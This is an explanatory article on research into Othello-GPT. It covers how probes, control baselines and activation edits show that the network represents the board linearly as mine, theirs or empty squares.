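# Board-State Representations in Othello-Playing Sequence Models

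## Othello, the network trained on its moves, and how to look inside it

Othello-GPT is a neural network that predicts the next move in games of Othello, a two-player board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to study whether a language model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence comes to represent whatever produced the sequence or relies on surface statistics. The network is a transformer, the design that underlies ChatGPT and other current language models, but it is a tiny fraction of their size. They trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. It still predicts legal moves almost without error, although the legality of a move depends on discs that may have changed colour several times since the game began. Othello suits the question because researchers can replay a list of moves to recover the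 exact board, then check what they find inside the network against it, square by square.

The idea came from chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games, in a notation that gives each move as two squares, so that f1b5 means a piece going from f1 to b5. This notation let them test the network through its ordinary input. They gave it a list of moves followed by the starting square of the piece that moved next in the real game, and checked where it predicted the piece would land. With the full training set, 97.7% of these predictions were legal, compared with 74.0% when the network was trained on 15,000 games. Whether a landing square is legal depends on which piece is moving and what blocks its way, so the network was somehow keeping track of the pieces, though Toshniwal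 and colleagues left open in what form. Li and colleagues chose Othello, which has simpler rules, and looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained on its moves. Work on chess has also continued. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark of ten million games in which models are trained directly to give the complete state of the game after every move.

### The rules, with one position to follow

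The players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs stand in the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc (papers on Othello-GPT mostly say "flanking"). The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* defines outflanking as placing a disc so that an unbroken row of the opponent's discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, has a disc of the mover's colour at each end. The mover must then turn over every disc in every row that the new disc has flanked. Flipped discs do not cause further flips, so a row changes colour only if the newly placed disc is at one end of it. Players must pass if they cannot flank any discs, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever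 has more discs wins.

Li and colleagues name each square by a letter for its row and a number for its column, so that A4 is the fourth square of the top row and C4 lies directly below B4. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4, and Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. (The federation's rules use the mirror image of this setup, with openings at C4, D3, E6 and F5.)

Suppose Black opens at C5. The new disc and the black disc on E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. White replies at C4, which together with E4 encloses the black disc on D4, and that disc turns white. Black is now to move on the following board, where B and W mark discs and a plus sign marks a legal move:

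```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
A   . . . . . . . .
B   . . + . . . . .
C   . . + W B . . .
D   . . + W B . . .
E   . . + W B . . .
F   . . + . . . . .
G   . . . . . . . .
H   . . . . . . . .
```

| Black's move | Rows it flanks | Discs that turn black |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | C4, closed by D5 | C4 |
| C3 | C4, closed by C5; D4, closed by E5 | C4, D4 |
| D3 | D4, closed by D5 | D4 |
| E3 | E4, closed by E5; D4, closed by C5 | D4, E4 |
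| F3 | E4, closed by D5 | E4 |

As Li and colleagues point out, the rule is an OR on top of an AND. Along any one line, two things must hold together: opposing discs run outward from the empty square without a gap, and a disc of the mover's own colour closes the run. Across the eight lines that leave the square, a single success is enough. In symbols, with *d* for one of the eight directions and *k* for the length of the run,

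$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\;\bigvee_{k=1}^{6}\big[\text{theirs}(s+d)\wedge\dots\wedge\text{theirs}(s+kd)\wedge\text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)\big].$$

B4 fails the AND condition because the three white discs below it are followed by F4, which is empty and would need to hold a black disc. E3 satisfies the OR condition in two directions, so it would still be legal through D4 and C5 if the disc on E4 were black.

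*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square (C5 in this position), to an empty square that flanks nothing (B4), and to a square that would be legal only for the other side (C6, where White could flank C5). To rule out moves in the third class, a network that predicts both players' moves needs to know whose turn it is as well as where the discs are.

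Predicting legal moves therefore involves two separate rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separates them by defining a game as a starting board, a validation rule that maps a board to its legal moves, and an update rule that maps a board and a move to the next board. The formula above is the validation rule. The update rule makes the board hard to follow, because one move can change discs far from the square played, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Nanda considers the Othello board much harder to compute from a list of moves than the chess board, where pieces never change colour.

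### Moves as words

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word, or token. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. These are arbitrary labels to the network, because each token begins as a random vector and the input doesn't indicate that C4 lies below B4.

Colour is missing too. The position above reaches the network as the two tokens C5 and C4, with no sign that Black played one and White the other. White's disc on D4 has no token behind it at all: it was there at the start, in black, and changed colour because of a move elsewhere. Even the turn takes some working out. In the games Cao and colleagues used, nothing marks a pass, and the same colour simply moves twice in a row, so that they had to replay each game to know who was to move. (Some software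 versions of the network have a 61st token for passing.)

Li and colleagues trained one network, the synthetic model, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with about 3.8 million more for validation. They trained a second copy, the championship model, on about 112,000 of roughly 140,000 human tournament games and kept the rest for validation. A game has at most 60 moves, and the network reads the first 59, predicting the next move at each point. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the move actually played.

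When moves are chosen at random, with every legal move equally likely, the best possible prediction divides the probability evenly among the legal moves and gives none to the rest. After C5 and C4, for example, B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3 should each get 20%. Strategy doesn't help with this task, whereas a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero starts from the rules and trains to win. In the games Nanda looked at, the network came close to the best possible prediction. Legal moves had nearly identical log-probabilities of about −2, or about 13% each, while illegal moves were around −11, below 0.002%.

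### Inside the transformer

The network has eight blocks, numbered here from 0 to 7, and about 25 million weights. At every position in the move list it keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the embedding of the move at that position, a list of 512 numbers that training has fitted to that token, together with information about the position's place in the sequence. Each block then reads the vector and adds something to it, in two steps. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, set this out in a form close to the following, where $x_t^l$ is the residual stream at move *t* on entering block *l*:

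$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8}\text{Att}_l^{h}(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

Each block starts with eight attention heads, which carry information between positions. For the current move, a head assigns a weight to that move and to every earlier one, but it cannot access later moves. It makes a compressed copy of each move's vector (64 numbers instead of 512), averages the copies according to the weights, expands the result back to 512 numbers and adds it to the current residual stream. One move can affect the calculation at another only through a head. For example, the network predicts Black's move after C5 and C4 from the residual stream at C4, and only a head can bring in the information that C5 was played.

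The second step is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 2,048 neurons per block and processes each position in the move sequence separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the residual stream, using its own weights. If the sum is clearly positive, the neuron fires and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fired. If the sum is clearly negative, it adds almost nothing. A single neuron can therefore respond to a combination of conditions, such as an empty square next to an opposing disc, if the residual stream already carries those conditions in a form that the weights can pick out.

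The unembedding follows block 7. It scores each token by comparing the final vector with that token's learned vector, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Research on Othello-GPT often returns to two consequences of this design. First, heads and neurons only add to the residual stream, so its content at any point is the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far. Nanda and colleagues rely on this to work out how much each head and neuron contributed to any linear measurement of the stream. Second, the transformer has eight blocks however long the game is, and it processes all 59 positions in parallel. If it computes the board, it therefore cannot do so by updating a stored board after every move, which would take as many sequential steps as there are moves.

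### Legal moves and the test for memorisation

Li and colleagues tested the synthetic model on games outside its training set by checking, at every step, whether the move with the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training, when its weights were random.

This is a lenient measure, since one safe guess per turn is enough for a perfect score even if the network has missed the other legal moves. Two later studies asked for more. Cao and colleagues let a copy of the network play whole games by itself, drawing each move at random according to the predicted probabilities, so that any probability left on illegal moves would sooner or later show up. Of 1,000 games, 885 were legal from beginning to end. Spread over 58 moves per game, that comes to roughly one illegal move in 500, many times the top-guess error rate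 but still rare. Chawla and colleagues retrained the same architecture on 20 million ordinary Othello games of their own and scored the entire distribution. With *P* for the ideal prediction, *Q* for the network's and *U* for an equal bet on every move, their score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution lies from the first. Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction 1. The network averaged 0.995.

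The size of Othello makes it unlikely that the network memorised the games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives estimates of about 10<sup>58</sup> possible game records, assuming about ten choices per move over 58 moves, and about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions. Twenty million games do not cover every way of playing even the first dozen moves.

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether memorized sequences could explain the network's performance. They built a skewed training set, again of 20 million games, that left out every game opening with C5. This removed one of the four possible first moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02%, and they conclude that memorization cannot account for the performance.

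They note as a caveat that different move lists can lead to the same board. For example, C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both end with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white ones on C6 and E4. The second list does not open with C5, so games that begin with that list stayed in the skewed training set. Some boards in the withheld quarter had therefore already occurred in training games. But the network receives only moves. If it benefited from training on games that reached the same board by other moves, it must in some way have treated two different lists as equivalent, which it could not do just by recalling sequences.

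The skewed-data test is strong evidence against rote memory but much weaker evidence for an internal board. A network could also predict legal moves in unfamiliar games by using a large enough collection of rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Even a perfect legal-move score would not show whether the network uses such rules or tracks the discs. Finding out requires examining its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and making a prediction.

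### Probes and interventions

The usual instrument for reading activations is a probe. To find out whether the network represents the disc on D4, a researcher runs it over thousands of games, records the 512 numbers of the residual stream after some block at every move, and notes next to each record what stood on D4 at that moment, which a simple replay of the game reveals. The probe is a small classifier that trains on these pairs to guess the square's state from the numbers. The network itself stays frozen throughout. A linear probe computes

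$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where *x* is the residual stream and *W* a matrix with three rows, one for each state the square can be in. A nonlinear probe puts a layer of hidden units in between and can pick up more complicated relations. Repeating the exercise for all 64 squares gives a full board, which the researcher can compare with the real one on records that the probe has not trained on.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses that information. As Nanda and colleagues note, probing is correlational, not causal. A probe's accuracy can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may be computing the board itself. The residual stream surely holds some record of the moves, and Nanda observes that, in the extreme case, a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and compute the board from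 scratch, so its accuracy would reflect its own ability rather than the network's. Toshniwal and colleagues also worried about the complexity of probes, and gave this as one reason for testing their chess network with prompts. Second, the information may be present only as a by-product of some other calculation, with no effect on the predicted move.

An intervention addresses the second danger. The researcher pauses the network partway through a prediction, changes the activations so that they represent a different board, lets the remaining blocks run, and checks which moves the network predicts. In the running position, for example, changing only D4 from white to black makes D3 illegal for Black, because a disc there would no longer flank any white disc. B4 and F4 become legal, since a single white disc now separates each of them from the black disc on D4. The other four moves remain legal,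 including E3, which still flanks white along the line through E4, though no longer through D4.

If the network uses its representation of D4 to pick moves, the edit should shift probability from D3 to B4 and F4. Otherwise, the predictions should still fit the board that the moves actually produced. No legal game leads to the altered board, because each side always has three discs after two moves, and here Black has four and White two. A network that gets the moves right on this board therefore cannot have memorized the position from its training games.

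## Reading the board with nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream after each block to look for a representation of the board. They used the absolute encoding, which labels a disc black or white regardless of whose turn it is. In the running example, the vector at C4 is paired with the labels white for D4, black for D5 and empty for B4.

Each probe reads one square at one depth. Kenneth Li, the paper's first author, describes the probes as 64 independent classifiers in his Gradient essay *Do Large Language models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). Li and colleagues had each probe choose between black, white and empty because predicting only whether a square is occupied is too easy. A square outside the centre is occupied once its token has appeared in the move list, so its occupancy is a linear function of the moves. The colour of a disc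 depends on all the flips since it was placed and is generally a nonlinear function of the moves, though a short program can compute it.

They split the pairs of vectors and labels at random, training the probes on 80% and measuring error rates on the other 20%. Because they split positions rather than whole games, neighbouring positions from the same game could be divided between the training and test sets. This may make the measured error rates slightly too low, but it applies equally to every network they compared.

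### Two kinds of probe

In the linear probe, $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, each of the 512 numbers counts for or against a state by a fixed weight, regardless of the other numbers. The nonlinear probe computes

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2x)\big).$$

Each of the nonlinear probe's *H* hidden units computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero, and the matrix $W_1$ combines the results into three scores. Because of the ReLU step, the effect of one number in *x* on the scores can depend on the values of the others.

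Li and colleagues trained both kinds on the synthetic model and on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong:

| After block | Linear, random network | Linear, synthetic model | Nonlinear, random network | Nonlinear, synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
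| 2 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of these error rates never exceeded 0.09 percentage points.

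The error rate of linear probes on the trained network never fell below 20%, or about 13 wrong squares per board, and training the network had lowered it by only five to eight percentage points. Adding a hidden layer to the probes reduced the error rate to 1.7% after block 6 (the seventh layer), or about one wrong square per board. The error rate rose to 4.6% after the last block, perhaps because that block's output is used to score moves rather than describe discs. On the championship model, the lowest error rate for probes with a hidden layer was 9.4%.

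The probes do much better on the random network than a constant guess would, even though that network has learned nothing about Othello. An average of about 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Li and colleagues are not surprised by the gap, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Each token starts as its own random vector, and attention heads with random weights still mix the vectors of earlier moves into the current one. A probe can learn to detect the trace that a move to D3 leaves in this mixture and predict from it that D3 is occupied.

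A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, which make up 47% of the total, giving an error rate of about 23.5%. The error rate for the random network is only a few percentage points higher, and the rates for linear probes on the trained network are at most about three points lower. This rough comparison suggests that the linear probes recovered the positions of the discs but very little about their colours, and that adding a hidden layer mostly improved the recovery of colour.

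### Probe width, depth and the age of a disc

Li and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units and found that wider probes were more accurate. They attribute this to wider probes being better able to capture what the activations contain. But accuracy would also rise with width if the wider probes were computing more of the board state themselves, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

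"Emergent World Representations" describes probe accuracy as peaking midway through the network, in line with studies of natural language, where probes read linguistic properties best from the middle layers. This description fits the championship model better than the synthetic one, whose error rate kept falling until block 6, the second-to-last block.

Li and colleagues also sorted the validation examples by how many moves a square had been in its current state. For probes with a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy first rose with the age of the state and then fell. They conclude that the network's representation takes time to reflect a change on the board and later loses this information.

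"Forgetting" is a loose word for the second effect. The network builds a new vector at every move from the current token and from what its attention heads retrieve from earlier positions, rather than keeping one board that fades over time. Lower accuracy on old states means that they are harder for the probe to recover from that vector. Age is also tied to the stage of the game, because a square can only have been in the same state for 40 moves if the game has lasted that long. Some of the decline could therefore come from late positions being harder in general.

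### Whether the probe computes the board itself

A hidden layer helps because it can compute things that a linear probe can't, which strengthens the concern that the probe computes the board state itself. This concern also applies outside Othello. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training examples could learn any task, provided that the vectors it reads preserve all the information in the input.

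Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That estimate would not help with Othello-GPT, because the input already contains all the information, and the question is whether the network has turned the moves into something closer to a board. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that nonlinear probes can reveal structure that linear ones miss, but warns that with an arbitrarily powerful probe, a positive result may be due to the probe rather than the representation.

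As a control for this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the same task, using a network with random weights. A probe that could work out the board from any jumble of past moves should have done well on both networks, but its error rate on the random network never fell below 25.4%. Adding a hidden layer to a linear probe lowered the error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points on the random network, compared with 10 to 20 points on the trained one. The probe therefore relies on something the network acquired in training to find the colours.

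The change from block to block supports this. The attention heads in block 0 can already reach every earlier move, so a probe that needed only the moves should improve little in later blocks. Instead, the error fell from 11.3% to 1.7% over the next six blocks, and it did not fall this way on the random network. Nanda also takes the failure on the random network and the differences between layers as signs that the probes had found something real, but calls the probing evidence suggestive and far from conclusive.

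The comparison between trained and random networks does not control for how well each network preserves the moves. To compute the board, a probe would need the order of the moves and who made them, and random attention heads may blur both. The probe may then fail on the random network because it lacks usable input, while a trained network might represent the moves more clearly and leave more of the computation to the probe. A fairer comparison would give the probe a good record of the moves directly. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) has since used a baseline of this sort, in which knowing who placed each disc, without any flips, already gives 80% accuracy.

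An untrained network can also be a misleading baseline in work on language. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. Accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which would suggest that training had added almost nothing. They then gave the probes a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they call selectivity, was 31.4 points for the trained layer but only 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network had therefore relied more on the identity of the words to reach a similar score, and the raw comparison had understated what training did for ELMo. With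 Othello-GPT, the worry is that the comparison overstates the effect of training. In both cases, a gap in accuracy depends on both what the network has computed and how easily a probe can access the raw input.

Control tasks also showed how well a probe with a hidden layer can learn random tags. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech.

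*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe. Li and colleagues did not report one, and it isn't obvious what a good one would look like for Othello. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to those of whole sentences. The colour of the disc on D4 is more like a property of a sentence, since it can depend on every move so far.

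The other gap is that the network may compute most of what determines a disc's colour and the probe may compute the rest. Comparison with the random network can't rule this out, because the random network has no partial result for the probe to complete.

A nonlinear probe can predict a property even after the information a linear probe would use has been removed. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), researchers took activations from networks that model atoms and removed everything that a linear fit could predict from chemical composition. A linear probe then explained about 0% of the variance in average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A nonlinear probe built from decision trees explained between 68% and 95%, because it could reconstruct the mass from nonlinear traces of composition that remained in the activations.

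### "Nonlinear in an essential way"

Li and colleagues inferred from the failure of the linear probes that, if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form. Their conclusion calls it "nonlinear in an essential way". They also edited the activations through the nonlinear probes, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This makes it hard to argue that the board came only from the probes. It doesn't settle the form of the representation, because an edit could change the right activations even if the probe itself does the last step of computing the board from them.

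Nanda suspected such a step, in which the probe reads two features that the network stores linearly: whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and which colour that player has. Let *a* be +1 if the disc is the mover's own and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let *b* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *a* and *b* are equal, and white when they differ. This kind of comparison is called an exclusive or (XOR). In the running position, Black is to move and D4 is the opponent's, so *a* = −1, *b* = +1, and the disc is white.

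A linear probe can't make this comparison. Any weighted sum of *a* and *b* has the same average over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so no threshold separates them. Two hidden units are enough, however:

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b)+\text{ReLU}(-a-b) = |a+b|,$$

which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Even the narrow 10-unit probes that Hewitt and Liang found more selective could therefore have taken this step. Limiting the size of a probe guards against memorisation and long computations, but not against a single comparison between two features.

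There is good evidence that the network represents both the player to move and the board relative to that player. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a copy of the network on 5 million random games, and linear probes identified the player to move with over 99% accuracy. Nanda, and then Nanda and colleagues, found that linear probes read the board almost perfectly when the labels are mine, theirs and empty, which led to the revision of the 2022 conclusion.

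Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had believed the representation was truly nonlinear. Wattenberg later co-wrote the 2023 paper that showed it was linear.

To look for further copies of the board, researchers in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained linear probes that reached 99.4% accuracy, deleted the directions these probes used from the activations, and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, no better than picking one of three states at random. This is strong evidence against a second linear copy of the board, but it does not rule out a nonlinear one. The atomic-mass experiment shows that a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover a lot of information after a linear deletion.

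## The linear encoding of squares as mine, theirs or empty

Nanda found the relative encoding in a weekend project of about 20 hours and published it in March 2023. The project began with a doubt about the 2022 result, because the failure of the linear probes seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a transformer stores each feature it computes as a direction in the residual stream, where any neuron in the next block can access it with a weighted sum. Nanda expected this because a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

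### A neuron that fired on alternate moves

Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that ended with G1 instead of H1, which made C1 illegal as the next move. Nanda then used activation patching, running the network on the altered game while copying in one activation at a time from the original run, to see which ones raised the score for C1 again. Neuron 1393 in block 5 recovered 75% of the difference in that score.

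To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games, picked the 1% of moves on which the neuron fired most strongly, and averaged the boards. Some of these boards had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the reverse. In some games the neuron fired only on odd moves, and in others only on even moves. When Nanda reversed the colours on every other move before averaging, D2 always held a disc of the opponent and E3 a disc of the player about to move, which makes C1 a legal move if it is empty.

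A few other neurons gave a clear picture only with the colours reversed in this way. This suggested that the linear probes had failed because their labels were based on colour, while the network represented squares relative to the player whose turn it was. To test this quickly, Nanda kept the labels black, white and empty but trained separate linear probes for positions with Black to move and those with White to move, using the residual stream after block 6. Both were almost perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's positions once Nanda swapped its black and white outputs, though less well in the corners. For each square, the two probes' directions were nearly opposite.

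These first probes had an easier task than those of Li and colleagues, because Nanda removed games with passes and left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaves unusually. He checked the accuracy on 100 games.

### Why new labels make the code linear

The exclusive or of ownership and turn becomes a product if one writes *m* = ±1 for a disc of the player about to move or of the opponent, *p* = ±1 for Black or White to move, and *c* = ±1 for a black or white disc. Then

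$$c = mp, \qquad m = cp,$$

where the second equation follows from the first because $p^2 = 1$. Suppose that the network stores ownership and turn as directions *u* and *v*, with *r* for everything else in the residual stream:

$$x = m\,u + p\,v + r.$$

A linear probe can read *m* by taking a weighted sum that responds to *u* and ignores the rest, but it cannot read the colour. The four combinations of *m* and *p*, plotted on a plane, are the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, and no straight line separates the diagonals. Adding dimensions for *r* doesn't help unless *r* already contains the product of *m* and *p*. A nonlinear probe can compute that product in its hidden layer.

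A straight line could still classify three of the four cases correctly, but training on cross-entropy does not find such a line if the cases are equally common. The loss is then lowest when the probe ignores both features and gives each colour a probability of one half. This fits the scores of linear probes on black, white and empty, which are close to what guessing the colours would give.

The algebra also explains why the two probes have opposite signs. A colour probe can use the direction *u* when Black is to move, since *p* = 1 and *c* = *m*, but it needs −*u* when White is to move, since *c* = −*m*. A single colour probe for all positions would need both directions, which cancel.

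The claim that the nonlinear probes compute the product *mp* is still an inference. Nanda considered reverse-engineering a trained probe, but thought this would be laborious and studied the network instead.

The running example shows that a disc's colour and its relative label can change independently. After C5 and C4, Black plays D3, which turns D4 black again, and White replies at C2, which turns over only the disc on D3.

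| Last move | Player to move | Disc on E5 | Label of E5 | Disc on D4 | Label of D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| C4 | Black | black | mine | white | theirs |
| D3 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| C2 | Black | black | mine | black | mine |

E5's label changes after every move although its disc stays black, while D4's label stays the same although its disc changes colour twice. In general, players flip only their opponent's discs, which then belong to the player who has just moved. That player is the opponent from the next player's point of view, so flipped discs remain "theirs", while unflipped discs already on the board change labels. Cao and colleagues plotted how the decoded state of squares shifted when a move flipped one disc. They point out that the simultaneous shift in all the unflipped discs comes from this convention and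 is not a finding about the network.

### Accuracy with both sets of labels

Nanda and colleagues replaced the separate probes with a single linear probe at each depth, trained on all moves with the labels mine, theirs and empty. They had 3.5 million games for training, though the probes stopped improving after about 100,000, and they tested on 1,000 games held out from training. For comparison, they gave results for linear and nonlinear probes with the old labels. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got right in the later layers, in the paper's notation:

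| Probe | $x^4$ | $x^5$ | $x^6$ | $x^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

An accuracy of 75% means an average of 16 wrong squares per board, 98.7% means slightly less than one, and 99.6% means about one in every four boards. The simplest probe with suitable labels is therefore more accurate than a more powerful probe without them.

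In the same comparison, a baseline that always chooses the most common state of a square at a given point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. Another baseline, a linear probe on a randomly initialised network, scored only 34% to 37%. This result is hard to interpret because it is worse than always answering "empty" and far below the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues had measured on a random network with the old labels.

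In the results, the row for the new labels seems to start one block later than the others. Under $x^0$, the paper's notation for the embedding before any block has acted, the new linear probe scores 90.9% and the nonlinear probe 63.4%. If the 90.9% did come from the embedding, most of the board would be present before the network had looked at any earlier move. But Nanda and colleagues also report that a probe for whether a square is empty reached just 76.8% before the first attention layer, and 98.9% immediately after it. A probe that classifies 90.9% of squares correctly among three states must be right about emptiness at least as often, so its score fits the accuracy measured after that layer but not the accuracy before it.

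Two other sets of measurements fit this explanation. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues classified 88.7% of squares correctly after block 0, close to the 88.6% that Nanda and colleagues list under $x^1$. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports 90.8% accuracy for a linear probe with relative labels after the first block of the authors' own trained copy of the network. If the rows are indeed one block apart, the relative probe's lead is smaller than it appears in the table (90.9% to 88.6% after block 0 and 99.4% to 98.7% after block 5), but it still leads after every block for which there are figures.

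Cao and colleagues have since repeated the measurement on 1,000 held-out games. Their linear probes with relative labels scored between 99.4% and 99.5% after blocks 5, 6 and 7. They put all positions from each game in either the training data or the test data, so near-duplicate positions cannot account for the result.

### What a pass does to the rule

Nanda and colleagues define the labels by counting: black discs are "mine" at odd timesteps and "theirs" at even ones. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives the same rule and calls this view of the board egocentric. In a game without passes, the rule is exact. After *t* moves,

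$$p = (-1)^t,$$

and the network can get *p* from the position information in its embeddings without knowing anything about the board.

If White has no legal move, Black plays twice in a row, but the move list does not record the pass. From then on, the move count gives the wrong player to move until somebody passes again. Labels based on the count swap "mine" and "theirs" on every disc and leave empty squares unchanged. Scoring a probe against these labels would mark every disc wrong on a board that the network had represented correctly.

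With *k* passes so far, the correct formula is $p = (-1)^{t+k}$. The length of the move list does not determine *k*, so the network must infer from the disc positions at each point whether a player had no legal move. It therefore needs information about the board to determine whose turn it is, which in turn determines which discs are labelled mine and theirs. Including passes in the move list would avoid this problem because the players would alternate at every entry. Chawla and colleagues count the pass as a move in their definition of the game.

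Garg found that the original network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a pass. The error rate is about 20 times higher after a pass, but still low. A network that tracked turns only by counting moves would predict a move for the player who has none, so the result suggests that Othello-GPT usually accounts for the pass. Some of the legal predictions may be due to chance, however, since a random choice is more likely to be legal when few squares are left.

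### Smaller networks and edits at different depths

Hazineh and colleagues examined how large a network must be for the relative encoding to appear, and in which layers it affects the predicted moves. They trained networks with one to eight blocks and either one or eight attention heads per block on more than 20 million random games. On 500 validation games, the smallest network, with one block and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. The other four networks with reported figures scored between 98.6% and 99.9%.

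For the full-sized network, they compared linear probes with both sets of labels. The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe got right:

| After block | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

When the probe labels squares as mine, theirs or empty, its error falls from about six squares per board after block 0 to one every three boards after block 5, and then levels off. When it labels them as black, white or empty, the error doesn't change with depth. The smaller networks had similar errors at the same depths. For example, a probe after the first block did about equally well whether the network had one, four or eight blocks. Hazineh and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one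 player's moves, even in a network with a single block.

They then altered the board that the linear probe reads from the activations, one layer at a time, and used a learned inverse of the probe to turn the altered board back into activations. In one game, they flipped each disc in turn at block 5 and recorded how the score of a chosen move changed. Flips that should make the move legal raised its score, and flips that should make it illegal lowered it.

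Their more systematic test used pairs of possible moves from the same position. They gave the network one move, replaced the resulting board with the one the other move would have produced, and compared the network's scores for the next move with those it gave after the other move was really played. They measured the similarity of the scores with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, and averaged it over 50 games. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were at or near their most accurate there.

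Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in its middle layers and chooses its moves from that representation. An edit in a later layer would then change the board state only after the network had used it. They also suggest that the network may rely more on surface statistics late in the game, because few continuations remain.

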